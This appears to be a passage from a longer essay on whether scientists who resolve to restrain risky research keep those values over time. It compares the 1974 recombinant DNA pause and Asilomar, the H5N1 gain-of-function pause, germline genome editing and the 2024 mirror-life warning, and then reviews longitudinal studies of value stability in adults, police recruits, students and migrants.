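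Meselson kept working against biological and chemical weapons for decades, but this is weak evidence about what happens to people inside a weapons programme, because he never belonged to one. He visited, read the secret papers and went back to Harvard. Pasechnik ran an institute and had far more direct authority over the work than Meselson, but the only effective way he found to oppose it was to leave the country.

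## 1974 to 1982: the biologists who paused gene splicing and then resumed it

On 26 July 1974, eleven American biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments in gene splicing. They are an unusually good test case because they all stated the same concern together, before anyone knew the outcome. By 1980, most of the restrictions that followed the letter were gone, one of the eleven had made a fortune from the technique, and others had argued against laws to control it.

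Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. When scientists put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides, so they can make as many copies of a toad's or a virus's gene as they want. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and trades genes with other species, some of them dangerous. The scientists developing the technique feared that they might give the bacterium a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and that the gene would then spread outside the laboratory.

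In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz planned to grow the product in *E. coli*. When she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition", as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the *E. coli* step that autumn, nearly three years before he asked other scientists to hold off on experiments of their own.

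In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about an enzyme that made splicing far easier. He and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, had used it to combine two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Berg recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

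The seven did so, and four others signed with them: Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, all of whom were splicing genes. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. They asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans to use other animal DNA, such as the fruit-fly DNA that Davis and Hogness were already putting into bacteria.

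They wrote that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause should last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Because they had stated in advance the conditions for resuming the work, resuming it was not in itself a sign that they had abandoned their original values. It would have been a sign if they had stopped caring whether those conditions were met.

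### Asilomar and the guidelines

Scientists everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 of them, chosen by Berg, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. All eleven signatories attended.

The evidence was thin, and some of the scientists lacked relevant expertise. One working group proposed elaborate restrictions on work with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, demanded to know which of its members had experience handling the organisms that cause them, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, made the most useful proposal, which was to breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

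On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence and liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The next day they voted to resume the work under safeguards, with four or five people voting against.

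The organisers' report to the Academy, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), proposed that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as people learned more. It ruled out some experiments for the time being, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this into guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two scales of protection. The physical scale ran from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. The middle level of the biological scale required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

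Members of Congress and local politicians also wanted laws, and many biologists lobbied against such legislation. By October 1977 one of the biologists who had called for the pause was arguing that the evidence no longer supported his original fear and that a House bill would only delay useful research. No federal bill passed. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and its advisory committee voted for a broad exemption for *E. coli* experiments in September 1979. By about 1982 local committees handled most of the remaining oversight.

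### What became of the eleven

James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick and now ran Cold Spring Harbor, reversed himself fastest. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, another scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for progress against cancer. Watson was less willing to accept them, because the people who died might have had no connection with the research. He joined the call for a pause the next year. But on the second day at Asilomar, he called for the pause to end without the categorical restrictions in the plasmid group's report. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

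Watson came to regard the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine. In *Dangers in the lab?*, an interview recorded in 2008 and 2009, he explained that people should not regulate "when you have no quantitative estimate of the risk", since they could see all the good that would come of the research. Nobody had such an estimate in July 1974 either, but he had then treated ignorance as a reason to wait.

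By 1975 Watson had learned how much caution might hold back research, but he does not seem to have learned that the experiments were safe. The rules most restricted research into cancer viruses, a speciality of his laboratory, and he complained that people who worked on bacteria could "have the fun of recombinant DNA" while cancer researchers waited until 1979. He also disliked the campaigners for regulation, some of whom he thought were communists. Of the eleven, he is the most likely case of value drift, because he seems to have begun to give less weight to possible harm to bystanders. Still, he sincerely expected the work to help cancer patients, and he had been impatient even in 1973, when he said that the National Cancer Institute must either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless.

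Berg went on defending the pause after he had stopped believing in the danger. According to Distillations, the controversy left him hardly any time for research by 1977. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) acknowledged that the colleagues who had seen no risk had been right. They still thought it wise to have begun with strict rules and loosened them as knowledge grew, and they recommended the same approach to other uncertain hazards. They also counted it a success that Congress had passed no restrictive law, so Berg was defending his profession's independence as well as its caution. But he had given up his own experiment out of caution, and his later view fits the terms he had set in 1974, which makes him a good example of belief change.

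Cohen and Boyer acquired a financial interest during the pause, when Stanford applied for a patent on their basic methods in November 1974. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, found that Berg knew of the plan before Asilomar. Biochemists at Stanford objected. The university argued that owning the patent would help it keep the use of the technique safe, but Yi sees little evidence that it did.

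Cohen voted against the Asilomar statement, saying he could not support something without seeing the wording. He and Boyer have both criticised the process (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). In 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make hormones and other drugs in bacteria. When the company first sold shares to the public, in October 1980, the price rose from $35 to more than $80 within an hour, and Boyer's holding was worth over $60 million by the end of the day.

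Neither man had promised in 1974 to forgo a profit, and a company that followed the rules did not violate the letter. Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, had also proposed making medicines this way in 1969, before the pause. Boyer had more to gain from looser rules in 1978 than in 1974. But the rules also helped Genentech, because it built its genes from chemicals and the NIH treated synthetic DNA more leniently than DNA from human cells. A rival group at Boyer's university broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene.

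David Baltimore and Richard Roblin joined Berg in writing the summary statement, and Zinder and Sherman Weissman helped plan the conference. Hogness carried on with "shotgun" experiments, in which he cut up fruit-fly DNA and put the fragments into bacteria. One critic said this was probably the first time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade", and Time's *Doomsday* interpreted the remark as aimed at Hogness in particular. Yet the letter he signed had not asked him to stop. Of the eleven, Fredrickson names only Watson and Cohen among those who voted no at Asilomar. The others, including Davis and Daniel Nathans, apparently accepted the rules, though we can't tell from a show of hands whether they did so out of concern for safety or to keep politicians away.

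### Evidence or interest

Berg and many of his colleagues attributed the relaxation to what they had learned. The laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, came from a patient at Stanford's hospital in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. At Asilomar, Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented tests suggesting that it seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not enable K-12 to cause an epidemic. By then researchers could also work with weakened strains.

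Basic biology gave scientists further reasons to worry less. In 1977 they discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely than they had thought to make *E. coli* produce something harmful. Berg and Singer add that scientists also found species exchanging DNA in nature, which made the laboratory's mixtures seem less alien. On this account, the scientists always wanted to do the research without hurting anyone, and changed only their estimate of the danger.

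Susan Wright, a historian of science, rejects this explanation. Wright (2016) argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public settled the matter by pressing their interests, while the technical problems remained unresolved. Uncertainty lasted throughout the period, so the facts alone could not have determined whether the rules were strict or loose. The scientists at Asilomar had treated the question as a technical one in which they should have the leading say, and this shaped what followed. When Congress threatened their independence, they had a reason to look for reassuring findings and publicise them. The chapter "Derailing Legislation" in her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) discusses biomedical research as an "affected industry". Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) had also criticised the narrowly technical approach.

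The British record gives Wright's case some support. The British committee that oversaw the research included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy until about 1978, although scientists in both countries could read the same findings. Fears of falling behind foreign competitors then helped align the two policies.

If self-interest drove the change, we would expect money or the threat of legislation to come before the evidence. The documents Wright cites help date several of the steps.

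| Date | Safety evidence | Rules and legislation | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | None beyond general knowledge of bacteria and viruses | Voluntary pause begins (July) | Stanford applies for the patent (November) |
| 1975 | Anderson and Smith present their tests of K-12 (February) | Scientists at Asilomar propose strict rules (February); Senator Edward Kennedy holds a hearing (April) | |
| 1976 | Specialists in gut bacteria meet at Bethesda (August) | NIH issues its guidelines (July) | Boyer co-founds Genentech; companies meet the NIH director (June); the drug industry seeks changes to the rules (November) |
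| 1977 | Falmouth meeting (June) | Congress considers bills | Boyer and colleagues make a hormone in bacteria from a synthetic gene |
| 1978 | A journal prints the Falmouth papers | The last bills fail; NIH begins to relax the rules (December) | |
| 1979 | Scientists dispute new results | Advisory committee votes for the *E. coli* exemption (September) | |
| 1980 | | | Genentech sells shares (October) |

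Commercial interest in gene splicing came before the strictest rules. Berg knew about the patent when he went to Asilomar and still helped write demanding guidelines, which the NIH adopted in the year Boyer started his company. Commercial interest was therefore not strong enough in 1975 or 1976 to prevent strict controls. According to an article sent with Fornell (1977), *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, industrial researchers applauded the safety provisions but complained that the rules blocked work on *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce most antibiotics, by requiring containment facilities that did not exist.

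The threat of legislation also came before the most reassuring evidence. The Falmouth meeting took place while Congress was considering bills, and the meeting's chairman reported the outcome to Fredrickson, by then the NIH director, in a letter of 14 July 1977. Ten days later the New York Times ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". Scientists outside the meeting could not read the full papers until the following year. This fits Wright's argument, because opponents of the bills could quote the conclusion before most people could check it. But the NIH did not substantially relax the guidelines until almost eighteen months after Falmouth, so the evidence on the fear that had attracted most attention, an epidemic of altered *E. coli*, did come before the change.

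The NIH relaxed its rules before it had enough evidence on other questions. Critics of the 1979 exemption pointed out that the NIH had not answered many of the questions raised at Falmouth. Weakened bacteria had survived in human volunteers better than predicted. Two NIH scientists had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria to see whether it could infect mice. They found the results reassuring, but their critics thought the same results pointed to a danger.

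The case of Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, shows that convenience was not the only reason biologists became less worried. In August 1974 he sent hundreds of scientists a sixteen-page memorandum supporting the pause, in which he promised to stop his own experiments and argued for tighter restrictions in some respects. He then spent years breeding the weakened strains, and in 1977 concluded from that work that K-12 posed far less danger than he had feared. When the strains later survived in people better than expected, he pointed that out to officials too, which he would have had no reason to do if he had only wanted to be rid of the rules.

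The wish for professional independence is harder to test as a motive than money because it fits both the caution and the relaxation, so neither shows which motive was at work in any one person. Scientists who feared outside control had reason to agree on strict rules in 1975, when politicians might otherwise have written them. Baltimore had opened Asilomar by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The same fear gave scientists reason to play down the danger in 1977, when politicians were trying to write rules themselves.

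The dates best fit a mixture of explanations. Most of the biologists seem to have kept their aim and changed their beliefs, and on the central question they had good reason to. Their interests probably affected how quickly they accepted reassuring evidence and how hard they looked for evidence of danger. This could happen without anyone caring less about safety, and psychologists have since run experiments on how money affects judgement. Berg and Singer could later point to millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, but that record cannot settle the dispute because nobody had it in 1978. Fredrickson also warns against using it to judge the people who met at Asilomar.

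### The questions Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. Berg and Singer wrote that the omission of ethical and legal questions was "deliberate", partly because the conference had too little time and partly because such uses still seemed remote. They thought safety was more urgent. Baltimore later defended the omission of weapons indirectly, telling Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

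Some biologists objected at the time. Jonathan Beckwith's group at Harvard had isolated a gene in 1969 and warned the public about where such work might lead. He signed an open letter with other members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. They did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and they wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies of the letter on the third morning, but the participants did not formally discuss it.

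At the end of the conference a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have a united scientific community. His government was already secretly expanding the biological weapons programme in which Ken Alibek would make his career. The Americans at Asilomar could not have known about the programme, and a session on weapons would hardly have stopped it.

Yi quotes a participant who later complained that the conference did "little or nothing" about the effect of big business on universities and society. Berg and Singer had both died by the conference's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. In an article published that month, Yi argued that histories of the affair had neglected people such as Mertz, who had thought about the social uses of genetic engineering since she was an undergraduate.

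The eleven signatories' letter had been about accidental harm from the start, so leaving these subjects out was not value drift on their part. Mertz had wider concerns. She had gone ahead with the SV40 project believing that putting DNA into *E. coli* was "still a long way" from changing people's genes. After her doctorate she went to England to work on tumour viruses by other methods, partly because the implications of genetic engineering troubled her. She was not at Asilomar.

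## 2011 to 2026: virus research, genome editing and mirror life

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that he had produced a strain of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In nature the virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records that Fouchier called the experiment "stupid", the result "very bad news" and the new strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had independently done similar work.

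Both men wanted to help the world prepare for a pandemic by finding genetic changes that would warn health officials when a wild virus was becoming more dangerous, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. They had this purpose before the criticism began. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* shows that the projects fitted research agendas that an American expert panel had set in 2006 and the World Health Organization in 2009. American spending on influenza research had risen from $196 million to $261 million in one year because officials feared such genetic changes.

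The American government's biosecurity advisers wanted the two teams to leave key details out of their papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause, for 60 days, any research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They later extended the pause, and while it lasted the advisers changed their minds and both papers appeared. The same 39 people and one other declared the pause over a year after it began.

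### Did the virologists change their position?

The gene splicers who signed the 1974 letter were worried themselves. In their statement of January 2012, the flu researchers instead defended their work as safe and important, and said they were pausing because of an "intense public debate", as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. Kawaoka argued in *Nature* the same month that it would be irresponsible not to study how the virus might become transmissible. When the group ended the pause, it gave much the same reason, that such a virus might emerge in nature at any time, which is a race argument with the virus as the rival.

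So neither man seems to have changed his values or even his beliefs. Critics such as the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that the findings would do little for vaccines or surveillance. Fouchier and Kawaoka had never agreed with either point. Fouchier's tone did change. He had earlier called his virus "one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by February 2012, with publication at stake, he was stressing, accurately, that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died.

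Governments imposed the later interruptions. In October 2014 the United States stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, though it exempted some projects. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case reviews, which both laboratories' projects had passed by 2019. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as the pause ended, as if work had continued in the background. Researchers may not have broken any rules, because the pause covered only US government funding. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy.

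### Genome editing: restraint without a moratorium

Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at Berkeley, helped turn the bacterial system CRISPR into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. She and her collaborators published the method in 2012, and she was astonished at how quickly other laboratories took it up. She received letters, including one from a woman who carried a mutation that predisposes people to breast and ovarian cancer. If doctors edited an embryo to remove such a mutation, the child's descendants would inherit the change, along with any mistakes.

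Early in 2015 Doudna gathered a small group in Napa, California, including Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter. They decided to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make a baby from an edited embryo, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. That December an international summit, which Doudna helped organise and Baltimore chaired, said such attempts would be irresponsible until researchers knew more about safety and there was "broad societal consensus".

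The wording then softened. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had moved from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known. Logically these positions are close, but the second makes the procedure sound like something scientists are working towards. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that a 2017 report from the American academies of science and medicine envisaged future use against serious diseases and asked for neither a ban nor a moratorium.

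In February 2017 the geneticist He Jiankui wrote on his blog that editing embryos for reproduction would be extremely irresponsible until researchers had solved the safety problems. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited embryos for reproduction, disabling a gene that helps HIV enter cells. *Parental Selective Reproduction* (Lavazza, 2019) quotes a verdict that the experiment was "misguided, premature, unnecessary and largely useless". A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Zadeh writes that He Jiankui had expected a Nobel Prize and still believes people will come to see him as a pioneer.

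This case does not show that He Jiankui lost his values, because his ambition is much better documented than his concern. The only sign that he shared the concern is his blog post, and he risked nothing by repeating what everyone in the field was saying.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making babies from edited embryos. They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave public notice and consulted other countries. Berg signed, as did Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had developed CRISPR with Doudna, and Feng Zhang, a rival pioneer of the technique.

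Doudna did not, saying that she preferred strict regulation that ruled out any use until the scientific, ethical and social questions had answers. A moratorium seemed to her indefinite, with no path towards responsible use. That objection is slightly odd, because the proposal set a term and described what would follow it. Baltimore also opposed a moratorium, because he thought formal rules would be hard to revise as the science changed. Two signatories of the 1974 letter had ended up on opposite sides, although both still thought that nobody should be making genome-edited babies yet. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, later gave sceptics of a moratorium some support, arguing that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law was likely to work and that people in the field should build a consensus they could adapt.

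Money does not easily explain why Doudna didn't sign. She had co-founded several companies that use CRISPR, but Charpentier and Zhang had founded companies too, and they signed. There is also little sign that her values drifted. Her 2015 position was already conditional, and by her own account hearing from families with genetic diseases made her less willing to rule the procedure out forever. That change gave more weight to people she had not thought about much before, and it is hard to say that her earlier self would have objected.

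The field has no agreed way to hold back someone who disagrees, and the temptation to go ahead has grown. In its July 2026 newsletter, the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), a group critical of heritable editing, highlighted an article by the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler. He linked new research on human embryos to commercial attempts to "optimize" them and called for a ten-year moratorium.

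### The scientists who gave up mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and experts usually put the possibility 10 to 30 years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still gave that range in November 2026.

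In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute said in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The group hoped to learn how life began and to use the bacteria to make long-lasting drugs. The foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota.

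In 1992 chemists at Purdue University had already pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Hardly anyone followed this up, because such an organism seemed so remote, and by Glass's account no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended the 2019 meeting. The geneticist George Church had even treated the isolation of mirror life as a safety feature. In *Regenesis*, he and Ed Regis described it as a contained system that would not affect other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*.

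Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to check. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, had been funding him since 2019 to study biological risks. In February 2022 he described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had sat on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers. Relman hoped to find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning and consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none of them could find one.

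Adamala joined a group that spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten all life. She had assumed that an immune system would find some way to detect any invader, and had not known how much it depends on the handedness of molecules. Her change of view "was very gradual," she told Zadeh. Glass heard the argument early in 2024 and began to feel ill, because he saw that his two decades of work on synthetic cells could help someone build a mirror cell.

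In December 2024 they were among 38 scientists, including Church, who published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Most of the group had at first doubted the danger. They now thought that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, escape the viruses that normally kill bacteria, and spread through ecosystems with no way to remove them. Unless compelling evidence to the contrary emerged, they wrote, nobody should create such organisms, fund attempts to do so or assemble a complete set of mirror genes or proteins.

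Adamala's change of belief is unusually well documented. She still wanted to understand how life works and to make useful medicines, but what she learned about immunology made one way of pursuing those aims unacceptable to her. She and her colleagues had not entered the field to make it safer. Their case therefore shows how researchers with ordinary scientific aims can come to stop, but it is weaker evidence of whether people who enter a field to make it safer keep that purpose.

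Most of the 38 gave up a distant ambition rather than their daily work. Adamala and her colleagues chose not to renew their grant, and her laboratory ended its work on mirror cells. They had made little progress by then, partly because of the pandemic. She and Glass still work on synthetic cells of normal handedness, and the warning says that much of this research should continue. Michael Kay of the University of Utah signed it and still makes mirror proteins for use as drugs, which the warning also does not seek to restrict.

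### What institutions decided, and who objected

Institutions have mostly heeded the warning, but without imposing binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the German government's biosafety committee independently examined the analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not fund work leading to a mirror organism, while Britain's main public funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. In February 2026, *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no sign of a moratorium from the major scientific bodies. The next month, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers asked researchers to agree on clear red lines. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford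 and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments to start on legislation and treaties now because these take so long.

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks the danger is overstated because a mirror organism would find little to eat and would face fierce competition from natural ones. He put it at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, and worries about what else scientists might forbid if they act 25 years in advance. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that the warning distracts from real biological threats and is starting to resemble "the boy who cried wolf". Other critics point out that some natural sugars come in both forms and that immune systems recognise both. These are fair points about an organism that nobody can test, and the signatories admit that their analysis is uncertain. They reply that underestimating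 the danger would be an irreversible mistake.

A narrower dispute concerns the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs far more efficiently than chemists can. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has worked towards one for about ten years. He thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that people are confusing them with mirror molecules. Glass would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, and Kay is undecided. Two other signatories, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, joined Evans, Callender and colleagues in asking for a more nuanced public discussion of the technologies that come before mirror life (*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, 2025).

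### Why it was easier to stop

People who explain the restraint over mirror life usually point to four advantages it had over the other two cases.

| | Bird flu, 2012 | Embryo editing, 2015 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | Surveillance and vaccines | Preventing inherited disease | Making drugs, which other methods can also do |
| Rival | The virus, evolving in nature | Any capable laboratory or clinic | No known group; evolution cannot produce it |
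| Money | A large public influenza programme | Companies using CRISPR, mostly for other treatments | About $4 million in the main US award, plus Chinese and European projects |
| Timing | After the viruses existed | About three years before the first births | At least a decade before anyone could succeed |

The lack of a product is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Adamala and her co-authors gave it as a reason, writing that the benefits were limited and that scientists could get them in other ways. It also fits the pattern of disagreement among the signatories, who agree about mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone needs, but begin to differ over mirror ribosomes, which may lead to marketable drugs.

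As far as anyone knows, the mirror-life researchers had no rival, but how much this influenced them is partly conjecture. It certainly removed one argument for going ahead. The flu researchers could say that nature might produce the virus first, whereas mirror life cannot evolve from existing life. Chinese scientists also signed the warning, which makes it harder to claim that China would go ahead regardless. The record cannot settle whether the 38 scientists would have held back if a competitor had been two years from success.

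Small investments plausibly made it easier to stop, but this is unproven. Adamala's grant was modest and had produced little, so nobody can separate the effect of the grant's size from the effect of slow progress. Zhu has a decade of work at stake and is among the leading objectors, as one would expect if sunk investment mattered. But he also knows better than most how hard the chemistry is, and Kay signed even though his laboratory depends on mirror molecules.

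Deciding early is not enough on its own. Doudna's group also spoke up before anyone had made a baby from an edited embryo, and He Jiankui ignored them. The 1992 warning came earliest of all and had almost no effect, because the danger seemed too far off to be worth anyone's time. An early decision probably helps because the work is easier to give up before companies and careers depend on it. It also leaves the 38 scientists' promise untested, since none of them can yet do what they have renounced.

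The usual list leaves out outside scrutiny, a condition for which the record is rather good. The participants in the 2019 workshop wanted to build things, and they missed the problem entirely. Esvelt was paid to look for the danger, and he and Relman later took the question to immunologists and ecologists who had no stake in mirror cells.

The mirror ribosome may be the first hard test of whether researchers in this field keep their original values. In 2025 Zhu wrote that his laboratory was still years away from making one. Glass has warned that if the laboratory succeeds, the estimate that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away will no longer hold.

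## What researchers found when they followed people into jobs and offices

Nobody surveyed the physicists or the gene splicers about their values before they entered their fields and again ten years later. Researchers have run repeated surveys of police recruits, conscripts, students and migrants, though mostly over months or a few years. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time. Hardly any of the people in these studies had joined an institution in order to restrain it. The studies can still show how much adults' values usually change, and how much of the similarity between colleagues existed before they met.

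### How stable adult values are

Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes power, achievement, security and conformity. The two that matter most for insiders are benevolence, which is care for the people around them, and universalism, which extends that care to everyone else. Psychologists group these two as "self-transcendence".

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioned 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. Rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, averaged 0.69 across the ten values over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. The correlation would be 1 if everyone kept the same standing relative to the others, so that whoever cared most about power at the start still did at the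 end, and about 0 if the early scores didn't predict the later ones. Squaring it shows that earlier scores predicted roughly 48 per cent of the later differences between people in the first period and 59 per cent in the second. People's values were fairly stable and became more so as they grew older, but they still changed considerably.

Rank-order stability cannot detect a change that everyone shares. If everyone in a laboratory came to care half as much about disarmament, the correlation could still be 1, because everyone's rank would be unchanged. Researchers therefore compare averages as well. Vecchione and colleagues found that over the eight years, self-transcendence, power, and the values concerned with order and tradition became slightly more important to their group, while achievement became less important. Young adults in general do not seem to stop caring about other people when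 they start their careers.

A German study followed people more like the insiders of the nuclear age. In 1985 researchers in West Berlin began to survey young people about life under the nuclear threat, recruiting many of them through teachers and activists. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 242 of them from 1999, when they were 28 on average, to 2017. These participants were highly educated peace activists and sympathisers. On a scale from 0 to 8, their average score for self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41, while their score for attachment to order and tradition rose more, from 4.67 to 5.16.

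These averages hide a good deal of individual change, since roughly 45 per cent of the variation in the activists' scores came from the same people answering differently in different years. The sample may also make the activists' values look more stable than they were, because anyone who had lost interest in peace could stop returning the questionnaire. And the scores measured general concern for others, so a person could stop opposing nuclear weapons without scoring any lower. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that idealism fades with age regardless of occupation. If a weapons scientist cares much less about other people at 46 than at 28, ageing is probably not the whole reason.

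### Police recruits, students and migrants

Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model holds that colleagues are alike mainly because similar people apply and stay. The rival explanation is socialisation, in which the setting changes people's values. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, set out to separate the two by measuring people's values soon after they entered a new setting and again later. Newcomers who already differ from other people in their first weeks have probably selected themselves, and any later move towards the setting's values is probably due to socialisation.

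Researchers first studied police trainees in England. In the second week of training, before working alongside experienced officers, the trainees already valued power and conformity more than other Britons their age did, and universalism and independent thought less. Nine months later, after they had spent time in prisons and other difficult places and had begun to make arrests, none of the ten values measured had changed significantly on average.

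The police result is weaker than it looks. Only 39 of the 81 trainees who began the study answered both questionnaires. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 34 to detect a medium-sized change, so they could easily have missed a small one. If a small change recurred every nine months, it would add up to a large one over a career.

The evidence for self-selection is firmer among students. Bardi and colleagues followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students through three years at an English university. From the first month, the psychology students cared more about benevolence and universalism and less about power than the business students did. The researchers then surveyed 107 people 8 to 11 months before they planned to start one of the two degrees and found a gap of the same size, so the first weeks of teaching could not have produced it. Over the three years, neither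 group moved, on average, towards the values of its future profession. But psychology students who were considering a lucrative career by their final year tended to value benevolence less than they had in their first, and it is unclear whether their plans or their values changed first.

The third group were Poles who had arrived in Britain within the previous three months and planned to stay for at least two years. Of these, 151 stayed and answered three times over a year and a half. They too were partly self-selected, since on arrival they were less attached to tradition, conformity and security than people of their age in Poland. But this time values also changed after the move. The overall difference between the migrants and Britons of a similar age fell from an effect size of 0.31 to 0.26 and then to 0.16.

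The migrants arrived caring about independence as much as the British did, and 18 months later they cared about it more, so they did not simply copy their hosts. The researchers had no comparison group of Poles who stayed at home and answered the same questions three times, so some of the change might have happened without the move.

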